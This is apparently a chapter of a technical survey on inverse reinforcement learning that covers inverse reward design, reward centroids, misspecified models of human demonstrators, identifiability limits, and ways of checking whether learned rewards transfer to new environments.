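The parameter β sets how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns the assumption into an inference about what she meant:

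P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · f̃) / Z(w).

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written, which corrects for intended weights that would make every proxy look good. No route in the training environment touches lava, so the lava count is zero in f̃ and in every term of Z(w). The weight on lava therefore affects neither the exponential for Alice's proxy nor Z(w). If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, reading Alice's reward doesn't change Rob's beliefs about lava.

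Computing Z(w) exactly would require Rob to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy. One shortcut is to sample a limited number of proxies. Another is to use ordinary IRL. Rob works out how it would behave under Alice's reward in the training environment, pretends it has seen β demonstrations of that behaviour, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them.

Rob then has to act under uncertainty. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The straight route takes four steps and crosses one cell of lava, while the detour takes eight steps on dirt. Rob considers lava weights of −20, 0 and +20 equally likely.

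| Route | Total if lava is −20 | If 0 | If +20 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the lava | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
| Round the lava | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average total drives across the lava, even though it knows that it knows nothing about lava. The average of the three weights is 0, which is also what Alice's reward function implied. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average total is always the same as planning with the average weights, so the uncertainty drops out. They therefore have Rob draw a set of candidate weights wᵢ from its beliefs and choose the route ξ with the best worst case:

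ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over i of wᵢ · f(ξ) ].

With this rule, Rob takes the detour. In a comparison before the main experiments, finding the worst candidate separately at each step and adding up the results worked better. A single candidate then doesn't have to contain the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

The rule also needs a reference point, because adding the same amount to a candidate's total for every route can change which candidate counts as the worst, even though it doesn't change which route that candidate favours. The researchers got the best results by setting every candidate's total for the average feature counts from training to zero. When Rob is in doubt, it then falls back on routes that resemble those it took in training.

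### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grids they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. They counted how often a robot entered lava.

In the simplest condition, the robot had a lava sensor, but nobody had thought about what weight to give it. In the second, two sets of sensors agreed on every terrain in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that takes the proxy literally can drive into lava in both conditions. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava. In the second condition, it did this by heading for the target that both sets of sensors agreed on.

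The last two conditions were more realistic because the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers describing each cell. When the proxy was a linear function of those numbers, the cautious robot again did much better than the literal one. When the proxy depended on a classifier with only the labels "dirt", "grass" and "target", all methods did worse. The classifier labelled some lava cells as the target before the reward was applied, which removed the sign that those cells were unfamiliar.

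Caution protects Rob only if its prior allows for lava being bad and its features distinguish lava from dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if Rob described terrain by its colour values, a weighted sum of those values probably could not express what Alice wants. The worst candidate reward function would then penalise lava too little or penalise the wrong terrain.

When these conditions do hold, the same rule keeps Rob away from anything new, including things Alice would have liked, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In the table, the detour scores 24 less than crossing the new terrain if crossing is worth +20, and 4 less if it makes no difference. Accepting the lower score makes sense when the alternative is losing the robot, but it makes little sense on a busy street, where almost every scene contains something that was absent from training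 and most of these things are harmless.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares the worst-case rule with one that subtracts a multiple of the variance across the candidate rewards, so the degree of caution can be adjusted. The variance of the straight route's total is about 267. Subtracting a hundredth of that leaves 3.3, so Rob crosses the lava, but subtracting a fiftieth leaves 0.7, so he goes round. Someone still has to choose the multiple without knowing what the terrain will be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer to be the better use of the uncertainty.

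### Planning with the average of all rewards that fit

Many IRL algorithms ignore the uncertainty and plan with whichever fitting reward training reaches. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call these methods optimistic because they succeed only if that reward leads to the right behaviour in the new setting. Worst-case methods can be too conservative and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with the average, or *centroid*, of the fitting rewards.

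The set of rewards that fit the demonstrations is unbounded, so an average exists only over a bounded part of it. In their early Bayesian algorithm, Ramachandran and Amir gave equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this seemingly neutral choice can give some policies more weight than others before any demonstrations. They instead bound the state values and advantages that a reward produces, and show that policies then start with equal weight.

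With these bounds, the average has a simple formula. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, the free state values in Cao and colleagues' formula are positive as often as negative, so they cancel in the average. After rescaling, what remains is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

For an optimal demonstrator, the average in a visited state is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other action. In a state the demonstrator never visited, every action gets the same reward, 1/k, where k is the number of actions.

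If the behaviour model is correct, a policy that is optimal for the average reward in the original environment is also optimal for the demonstrator's true reward there. The method needs only recordings, not knowledge of the dynamics. If an optimal demonstrator visits 20 states and the rarest appears in a tenth of the demonstrations, 60 sufficiently long demonstrations give the exact average reward with 95 per cent confidence.

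In a new environment, planning with the average reward guarantees the smallest possible average shortfall over the rewards within the bounds that fit the demonstrations. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether the coffee should go to the desk or to the meeting room. Delivering it to the right place is worth 10 and to the wrong place 0. Leaving it on a shelf within reach of both is worth 7 either way. A robot that picks one goal earns 10 or 0, an average of 5, while a robot that plans with the average reward chooses the shelf and earns 7. It wouldn't leave the coffee on the floor halfway, because that is worth nothing under either goal. Without the shelf, the desk and the meeting room tie at 5, and the robot delivers to the wrong place half the time.

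Averaging limits the expected loss from a misunderstanding but doesn't prevent the misunderstanding. The average is one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, chosen by a rule instead of by accident. For the maximum-entropy model, it is the reward that Fu and colleagues found to transfer badly. In the trolley example, the average for an optimal operator is 1 for the right button and 0 for the left, so the planner still presses the right button after the rewiring. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a grid whose arrow keys worked in reverse, and they describe their policies as trying to "re-play" the demonstrated actions.

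Averaging gives even less help in unvisited states. In the corridor where the cup moves to cell 1, no demonstration includes a state with the cup there. Every action in those states has a reward of ½, so the robot has no reason to walk towards the cup or away from it. Lava gets the same reward as any other cell that the demonstrator didn't visit.

Averaging the candidate rewards also hides how much they disagree. An outcome worth 5 under both goals has the same average as one worth 10 under one goal and 0 under the other. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) keeps this information by choosing the plan whose largest shortfall across the fitting rewards is smallest, as does Zhou and Li's PAGAR. The size of that shortfall indicates whether the data are good enough for the task. The robot can lose at most 3 with the shelf but as much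 as 10 without it, and in the second case more evidence would be worth having before it acts.

The largest shortfall is 16 if Rob crosses the lava (when the weight is −20) and 24 if Rob goes round (when the weight is +20), so minimising the largest shortfall sends Rob across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' rule sends Rob round, because it depends only on how bad the outcome is and not on what Rob might have missed.

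The rules disagree because the prior assigns equal probability to a disaster and a windfall. Suppose Alice had told Rob that unfamiliar ground is usually dangerous, with probabilities of 0.5 for −20, 0.4 for 0 and 0.1 for +20. The average weight would then be −8 and the straight route would be worth −2, so even a robot that maximised the average would go round.

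## Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

So far, the learner has mostly had a correct model of how the demonstrator's goal produces actions, and the difficulty has been that several goals would produce the same actions. The model can also be wrong about what the demonstrator knows, can do or is planning, in which case more data may only make the learner more confident in the wrong goal.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks from home to a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed can't explain the trip by a desire for coffee, so it infers that the person likes walking. On another day, the person checks the opening hours first and sees that the cafe is closed. The learner predicts the same walk, but the person stays at home.

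A learner can also infer the wrong preferences when it is mistaken about what someone can do. Suppose an employee always takes the stairs because the lift needs a key she doesn't have. A learner that believes she can use the lift infers that she likes the stairs and predicts that she will keep taking them after she gets a key. Forgetting is harder to model, because people forget some things and not others. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner that watches someone repeatedly reset forgotten passwords and concludes that the person wants to reset passwords.

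In their procrastination example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work has a utility of −1 for her on whichever day she does it, and finishing brings a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A rational agent would do the task on day 1 or never, but Alice waits until day 9 even though she cares about it.

Steinhardt and Evans had a learner infer R from her choices, assuming that she was rational apart from random slips. After she had waited six days, the learner was very confident that R was less than 1, meaning the task wasn't worth her effort. An assistant relying on that inference would expect her to miss the deadline and might take the task off her calendar. When she finished on day 9, the learner attributed the whole sequence to a high rate of slips. Its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started, so after nine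 days it had learned almost nothing about how much she cared.

A second learner allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a pattern in which people give extra weight to the present. For example, someone to whom effort feels half as heavy when it is a day away will always prefer to work tomorrow, and will keep putting the work off until time runs out. This learner never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. It did better because someone had built this particular bias into its model.

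In the third example, someone does 99 days of dull work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers a liking for dull work predicts 99 per cent of the person's actions correctly. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the learner predicts that the person will ignore it and keep doing the dull work.

A model with the right goal should predict all 100 days correctly, but only if it also correctly represents how the work leads to the goal. The margin for error is small even when the learner scores models by probability instead of counting correct predictions. Suppose the "likes dull work" model gives dull work a probability of 0.99 every day. The demonstrator does something else on day 100, so the model gives that action a probability of 0.01. The product of its 100 probabilities is the same as if it had given each day's action a probability of about 0.946. A model with the right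 goal therefore scores lower than the wrong one if it gives each day's action a probability of only 0.94 because it is imprecise about how people pursue such goals.

Steinhardt and Evans accept that real work contains clues to people's intentions, since people studying for an exam study differently from people who enjoy reading. But they point to the history of language modelling, where linguists expected models that represent the tree structure of sentences to predict text best, yet models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted it better. The data may also lack the clues. Internet companies mostly have short records of many people, or long records of what people do online, which would include a student's months of reading but probably not the exam.

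### Inferring mistaken beliefs along with goals

A learner could try to infer what the demonstrator believes as well as what she wants. In the earlier trolley example, the right button sends the trolley to the goods shed, G, and the left button sends it to an empty siding, X. Suppose the operator wants the trolley in G but has mixed up the buttons, so she presses left.

If the learner assumes that she knows the wiring, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives this press a probability of about 0.0001 if she wants G and 0.9999 if she instead wants X just as much. The press multiplies the odds in favour of X by about 8,100, so a learner that began with a 99 per cent probability on G now puts about 99 per cent on X. When somebody labels the buttons, the learner predicts that she will press left again, but she presses right.

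Even if the learner allows for mistaken beliefs, "wants G and has the buttons mixed up" and "wants X and knows the wiring" fit the operator's presses equally well. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, resolve this ambiguity with practice tasks whose goals the learner knows. If the operator presses left when told to send the trolley to the shed, the learner can detect the mix-up and allow for it in tasks where it doesn't know her goal.

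Reddy and colleagues use the maximum-entropy model but replace the real dynamics with T̂, the dynamics the person believes in. They look for the T̂ that makes the recorded actions most probable across all the tasks. The tasks need different targets because, with only one target, a belief that every action leads straight to it would explain anything the person did. They also tried restricting T̂ to outcomes that some available action could really produce, so that a person may confuse left with right but can't expect to jump across the room.

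The experiment used simulated people moving around a grid with scrambled controls. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which assumed that these people knew how the controls worked, failed to learn their rewards. It succeeded when it used their beliefs about the controls, inferred from practice tasks. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together, without practice tasks, did better than chance but much worse than the method that used them.

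The study's human participants were 12 players of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their key presses would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. The researchers built an assistant that inferred where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then fired whichever thrusters would take it there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

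This is only indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were correct. The assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which could have made the game easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may understand the physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much thought. Both explanations predict the same play, but explaining the physics to the players should help only if they misunderstand it.

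*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies demonstrators who plan with a simplified model of the world, called a *construal*. In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She treats all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. A learner that assumes she knows she can walk through the building infers that she prefers fast food, and would send her to the restaurant even when the bakery is on the street in front of her.

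Their learner considers every combination of a reward function R and a simplified version of the dynamics, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | D) ∝ P(R, T̃) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R, T̃).

Rane and colleagues compared a learner that jointly inferred the demonstrator's reward and beliefs with one that inferred only the reward, using three small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. In the hardest case, the simulated walker preferred pink but didn't know that some blocks had passages through them. She could reach pink without a passage in only one maze, so she went to yellow in the other two. The reward-only learner confidently inferred that she preferred yellow. The joint learner correctly inferred that she preferred pink, because a preference for pink combined with ignorance of the passages explains all three walks.

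The researchers also showed the walks to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70 per cent identified the preferred goal, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the three other cases. Their judgements correlated more closely with the joint learner (0.97) than with the reward-only one (0.76), though four cases are very few for a correlation. The instructions told participants that some walkers might overlook the passages. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use this information when they are given it, but does not show that they would think of it themselves. The joint learner was also given this information, since the researchers wrote its two possible construals by hand.

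Both methods treat the person's beliefs as fixed, although someone playing an unfamiliar game is usually still learning. The algorithm may then mistake the person's early errors for preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on modelling people's limitations assumes that a person's policy doesn't change. The paper aims to infer the reward function of a demonstrator who improves over time, without assuming that the person is noisily optimal.

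### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from irrationality

Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which, unlike in the examples so far, the wrong goal may not lead to a wrong prediction. Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in a wide range of situations. Yet he may not value it at all, and an assistant that offered him cigarettes at random moments wouldn't be helping him.

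*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner is given the person's policy π for every situation, so further observation would add nothing. It has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

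Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward. An office worker who brings coffee to her desk each morning might, for example, be any of the following:

- someone who wants nothing and carries coffee regardless, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- someone who gets a reward of 1 for each action she in fact takes and 0 for any other, and who always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
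- someone who gets −1 for each action she in fact takes and 0 for any other, and who always takes the worst action available.

For any true pair (p, R), there is an opposite pair in which the worker's reward function is −R and her planner reverses the sign of any reward before planning as p would. Under the opposite pair, she hates having coffee at her desk but plans as if she wanted it. Both pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing her cannot show which pair is correct. The difference matters only when somebody acts on her behalf, since a robot that maximises −R will keep coffee away from her.

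The usual preference for simple explanations does not rule out these alternatives, absurd as they look. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair. Adding an instruction to apply p to R turns any pair that fits the behaviour into a program for π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each of the three absurd descriptions in the list takes only a few lines to build from π, so they are all close to this minimum. The opposite pair takes only a few lines more than the true one, because it adds two minus signs.

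The proofs assume a programming language in which such steps take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a realistic planner has to record the exact size of every bias, such as how much more irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity still isn't enough to distinguish the true goal from its opposite.

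Their poker example shows that the problem can arise in ordinary situations. Alice holds a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want Bob's money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems confident. These goals are opposites in this hand. One could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that test assumes she would use the knowledge sensibly.

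Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply them. People often agree about each other's motives, so they presumably share many such assumptions. The result applies to a learner that assumes nothing about the planner except simplicity, whereas the three standard behaviour models all assume far more.

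*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses supervised learning to infer reward from behaviour, including the behaviour of people who act far from optimally, without specifying a behaviour model in advance. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the training examples must be labelled by somebody who already knows what the people in them wanted. The learner must also assume that a new person's behaviour reflects her goals in the same way as theirs did.

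### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how wrong a learner's assumptions about the demonstrator can be without causing harm, given unlimited data. The learner assumes a behaviour model f, but the demonstrator follows another model g. The learner settles on a reward function R₁ for which f(R₁) equals the observed behaviour g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward function. The mistake is harmless if R₁ and R₂ always agree on whatever matters to the user. The table gives the results for two standards of agreement, both in the environment where the learner observed the demonstrator.

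| Assumed model | Harmless if only the best policies matter | Harmless if the ranking of all policies matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour that includes every action and in which the best actions are the most frequent in every state | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and other departures with no simple description | A wrong α |

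The Boltzmann model is the most robust to wrong assumptions about the demonstrator. Suppose a person chooses among three routes, taking the best one 50 per cent of the time, the middle one 10 per cent and the worst one 40 per cent. A Boltzmann-rational person with the same goals would never take the worst route more often than the middle one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will therefore rank the worst route above the middle one, but it will still identify the best route.

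The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates errors of any pattern fairly well, as long as the person chooses the right action more often than any particular wrong one. It does not tolerate the errors of the operator with the mixed-up buttons, who usually presses the wrong one, or of Alice the procrastinator, who waits on eight of the nine days when working would be better.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate find the discount factor result more surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. But their standard is strict, since the learned reward function has to produce exactly the right optimal policies or exactly the right ranking of policies for every possible true reward. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly the right ranking, but left the question open.

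### How large the error can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the same distance between reward functions as in the results on transfer, where 1 means that the two functions rank policies in opposite order. They prove that if the learner's discount factor or its model of the environment's dynamics is even slightly wrong, none of the standard models of the demonstrator can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated goals.

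The earlier detour example shows how this can happen. With a discount factor of 0.9, the demonstrator prefers a detour worth 9 to the direct route, worth 5. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.8 can explain her choices perfectly by inferring that the detour gives a reward of 49 and then −50 one step later, because 49 − 0.8 × 50 is also 9. A planner that uses this reward with her real discount factor values the detour at 49 − 0.9 × 50 = 4 and takes the direct route.

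The reward that causes the error is contrived, as in the worst cases for transfer. A learner that prefers small numbers might explain the detour with rewards of 1 and 10, which have a discounted sum of 9 at a discount factor of 0.8 and give the right plan at 0.9.

Skalse and Abate also consider a demonstrator whose behaviour differs slightly from the assumed model. If the model's predictions change smoothly with the reward, as they do for Boltzmann rationality and maximum entropy, no deviation is small enough to guarantee a distance below 1. Suppose someone in a corridor gains 0.01 by stepping right. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that she will step right 50.25 per cent of the time. If she gained 0.01 by stepping left instead, it would predict 49.75 per cent, so a deviation of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred goal. However, the distance ignores how much is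 at stake, and a robot's mistake about this goal would barely affect her.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic result and a reassuring one. They describe the reward by parameters θ, and the learner picks the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. The pessimistic result concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any recorded actions and any assumed model of the demonstrator, there is a demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet the learner's squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

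Hong and colleagues construct this demonstrator by taking a person with the right θ and making her unusually fond of the exact actions in the record. Suppose the record shows a slider at 1, which under the assumed model is evidence that the person likes high settings. The true demonstrator likes low settings but is strongly attracted to a very narrow band around 1. The band is so narrow that she rarely chooses it, so her behavior stays close to the model overall. A record of only such choices is therefore very unlikely, and Hong and colleagues don't expect to meet this case in practice.

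The reassuring result requires the assumed and true models to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, the log-probability of any action, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. An action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter increases then can't become attractive again later. Under this condition, Hong and colleagues bound the average squared error:

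E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × D.

Here θ̃ is the inferred value and θ* is the true one. D is the average *KL divergence* between the person's real action probabilities and those the model predicts for θ*. D is 0 for a perfect model, and about 0.01 if the model predicts a 50–50 split between two actions when the real split is 57–43.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ̃ whose predictions have the smallest divergence from the real behaviour. Divergence can't be negative, so it is at most D lower at θ̃ than at θ*. By the curvature condition, moving a distance d away from θ̃ raises the divergence by at least (c / 2) × d². So (c / 2) × ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² can't exceed D, which is the bound.

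Hong and colleagues also show that D is at most proportional to the error in the person's beliefs about the dynamics, or in the discount factor. Their experiments are consistent with this bound. When simulated demonstrators in small grids underestimated how often they would slip, or gave too little weight to the future, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the size of the bias. In Lunar Lander, they trained a policy to imitate ten human players, then moved the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play towards that policy. As they did so, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate, with no sudden jumps.

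In these experiments, the learner had to estimate a single number, either the value of a known goal or the position of a known landing pad. It had no other goals to choose from, so it couldn't mistake a person who wants coffee for one who wants a walk. The curvature condition can also fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

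Even when the condition holds, c may be tiny. When a person chooses between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the unknown is the gap in value between them, the curvature is p(1 − p). If the gap can be as large as 9, as in the trolley example, c is at most about 0.00012. With D = 0.01, the bound allows an error of nearly 13, which is enough to turn a gap of 9 into an inferred preference for the other button. The guarantee is weakest for people who choose reliably, because their behaviour changes little with the strength of their preference.

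Skalse and Abate raise two other objections to the reassuring result. First, it assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL. Second, it measures error by the difference between the reward parameters, which can be misleading. Doubling all the rewards changes the parameters a lot without changing any preference, while reversing the sign of very small rewards barely changes the parameters but reverses every preference.

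*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) avoids this dispute with a weaker requirement. It considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective, so that a reward function close to the true one fully explains the behaviour. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would, apart from the usual error from limited data. Misjudging how random the demonstrator is only rescales the reward, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's finding about α.

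The table sets the results side by side.

| Source | What the result assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | The learner knows all behaviour but nothing about planning, and prefers simple explanations | It can't tell a goal from its opposite |
| Skalse and Abate, on exact recovery | Unlimited data, and almost any reward function is possible | Some wrong models of random slips are harmless, but wrong dynamics or discounting are not |
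| Skalse and Abate, on the size of the error | The worst case over the possible reward functions, however little is at stake | A tiny modelling error can lead to a very different goal |
| Hong and colleagues, pessimistic result | Continuous actions, and a bias aimed at exactly the recorded ones | A tiny modelling error can lead to a large reward error |
| Hong and colleagues, reassuring result | One reward function fits best, and the models are strongly log-concave | The squared reward error is at most proportional to the modelling error |
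| *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | A reward function near the true one explains the behaviour of a noisy demonstrator | The learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator's behaviour |

The results are compatible, and Steinhardt and Evans's examples help show where each applies. The procrastinator example can be explained without the pessimistic theorem. If she cares about the task, a model of rational choice predicts her behaviour badly on most days, so D is large and even the reassuring bound permits a large error. A better model of procrastination should help, as it did in Steinhardt and Evans's calculation.

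The 99 days of dull work are more troubling. Wanting the goal, liking the work and any mixture of the two predict almost the same actions, so the probability of the data is nearly the same under each explanation and c is close to zero. A model that is only slightly wrong about how people pursue distant goals can then lead the learner to choose the wrong explanation over the right one, even if nobody designed the example to cause this error.

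## Telling a misread goal from a lack of skill

A robot can fail in a new situation without having misread the goal. In the parking example, the driver wanted shade, but the car could fail to find it at the second office for three reasons. It may have the wrong goal and drive competently to the bay by the door. It may have the right goal but plan too poorly to reach the shade. Or it may just repeat the turns that led to the right bay at the first office. Better evidence about the driver's wishes would help only in the first case.

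### Retraining on the learned reward

To separate these explanations, an experimenter can freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it in the new environment. This policy cannot be repeating movements from the old car park, because it has never driven there. The experimenter also trains a second policy in the new environment on the true reward, with the same algorithm and the same amount of practice. If that policy fails too, the task is too hard for the algorithm, and the experiment provides no evidence about the learned reward.

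Scoring both policies under both rewards helps distinguish a misread goal from a lack of skill. Suppose the true reward gives 10 for parking in the shade and 0 for anything else. The learned reward gives 10 for parking by the door, 4 for parking in the shaded bay, which is a longer walk from the door, and 0 for not parking.

| Policy in the new car park | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
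| Trained on the true reward, parks in the shade | 10 | 4 |
| Trained on the learned reward, parks by the door | 0 | 10 |
| Trained on the learned reward, circles without parking | 0 | 0 |

The last two policies both have a true score of 0, but for different reasons. Parking by the door earns more of the learned reward than parking in the shade, so the learned reward favours the wrong bay. The circling car earns less of the learned reward than it would have earned by parking in the shade, so its training failed, and the learned reward may or may not be wrong as well. The experimenter should also watch what the policy does, since a car that parks neatly by the door every time is clearly pursuing a goal. Fu and colleagues' moved-wall maze was a test of this kind.

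McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, applied the retraining step without changing the environment. They learned rewards from simulated judgements about which of two recordings was better, not from demonstrations. The recordings came from an agent that was training on the reward while it was still being learned. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this agent practised for between 1 and 8 million steps. As its practice increased, it ran better, but new agents trained from scratch on the resulting frozen reward ran worse.

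McKinney and colleagues suspect that the well-practised agent's recordings contained too little bad running, so the reward gave beginners poor guidance. If so, the reward could favour the right behaviour and still be hard to learn from. In their second experiment, an agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms. This result is easier to interpret because the researchers calculated the best policy for the learned reward directly, which ruled out poor planning as the cause of a failure. Some of the new policies still earned almost nothing, because the reward network had overestimated the reward in parts of the outer room, which the original agent rarely visited. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original agent.

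The length of training can also change the result. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in three simulated tasks. In one of them, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. If a policy earns more of the learned reward as training continues while its true score falls, the problem is an error in the reward that only a skilled policy can exploit, not a lack of skill.

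A wrong reward can also pass the test. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid, where an agent earned 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network seemed to ignore where the block had been before the agent moved. They suspected that its prediction depended only on whether a block was still visible, and tested this with hand-made images. When they removed the block altogether, the network predicted a reward close to 1, as if the agent had just covered it.

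They then put two blocks in the grid. The learned reward was now about 0 at a block and slightly negative elsewhere. These values were quite unlike the true ones, but new policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same learned reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that destroyed all the blocks, because the agent would head for that object. Passing the test in one new environment therefore doesn't show that the reward will work in another.

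### Why similar numbers can mislead

Retraining is slow, so researchers often use quicker checks, such as comparing the learned reward's parameters with the true ones or scoring the learned behaviour in the original environment. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows that both checks can mislead.

In their example, a robot car chooses between tighter and wider curves, and its user gives a short path and a smooth ride weights of 0.5 each. Estimate A puts these weights at 0.4 and 0.6, and estimate B puts them at 0.6 and 0.4, so both are equally close to the truth. On the first route, the user loses 0.08 in reward if the car plans with A and 0.52 if it plans with B. On a second route, to a different destination, the user loses 0.17 with A and nothing with B. Comparing the weights would therefore show no difference between the estimates, and testing only the first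 route would favor A, which is worse on the second.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that any nonzero angle between the estimated and true weights, however small, can lead to an arbitrarily large loss. They also compared random pairs of true and estimated weights in three simulated robot tasks. The correlation between how close the weights were and the reward earned averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between the reward earned in one situation and in another averaged 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. Because the estimates were random rather than learned from a user, these correlations may not hold for estimates from a good algorithm.

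The score in the original environment is the less useful of the two checks for detecting a misread goal, because an agent can earn the same score there whether it pursues the intended goal or the misread one, as in the corridor.

*Reward distance measures* compare two reward functions without training a policy, and ignore differences that don't matter. The best known is EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced. Its first step removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

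C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

Here S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently from fixed distributions, and E is the average over those draws. If somebody adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, the added terms cancel in this formula. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and turns it into a distance between 0 and 1:

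distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Scale and added constants don't affect correlation, so doubling all the rewards leaves the distance at 0. In the paper's experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in unseen environments.

EPIC samples transitions without accounting for the dynamics, so it includes some that can't happen. The trolley example shows why this matters. The table lists the total discounted reward for each combination of button and destination, under both the true reward and the fragile one that the learner stored by button.

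| Trip | When it can happen | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right button to the shed | Before the rewiring | 9 | 0 |
| Left button to the siding | Before the rewiring | 0 | −9 |
| Right button to the siding | After the rewiring | 0 | 0 |
| Left button to the shed | After the rewiring | 9 | −9 |

To keep the arithmetic short, we can skip EPIC's first step and use only the correlation. The correlation across all four trips is 0, which gives a distance of 0.71. It is 1 across the two trips that can happen before the rewiring, which gives a distance of 0, and −1 across the two that can happen afterwards, which gives a distance of 1. From the 0.71 alone, we can tell that the learned reward may not transfer, but not that it is perfect on one trolley and exactly backwards on the other.

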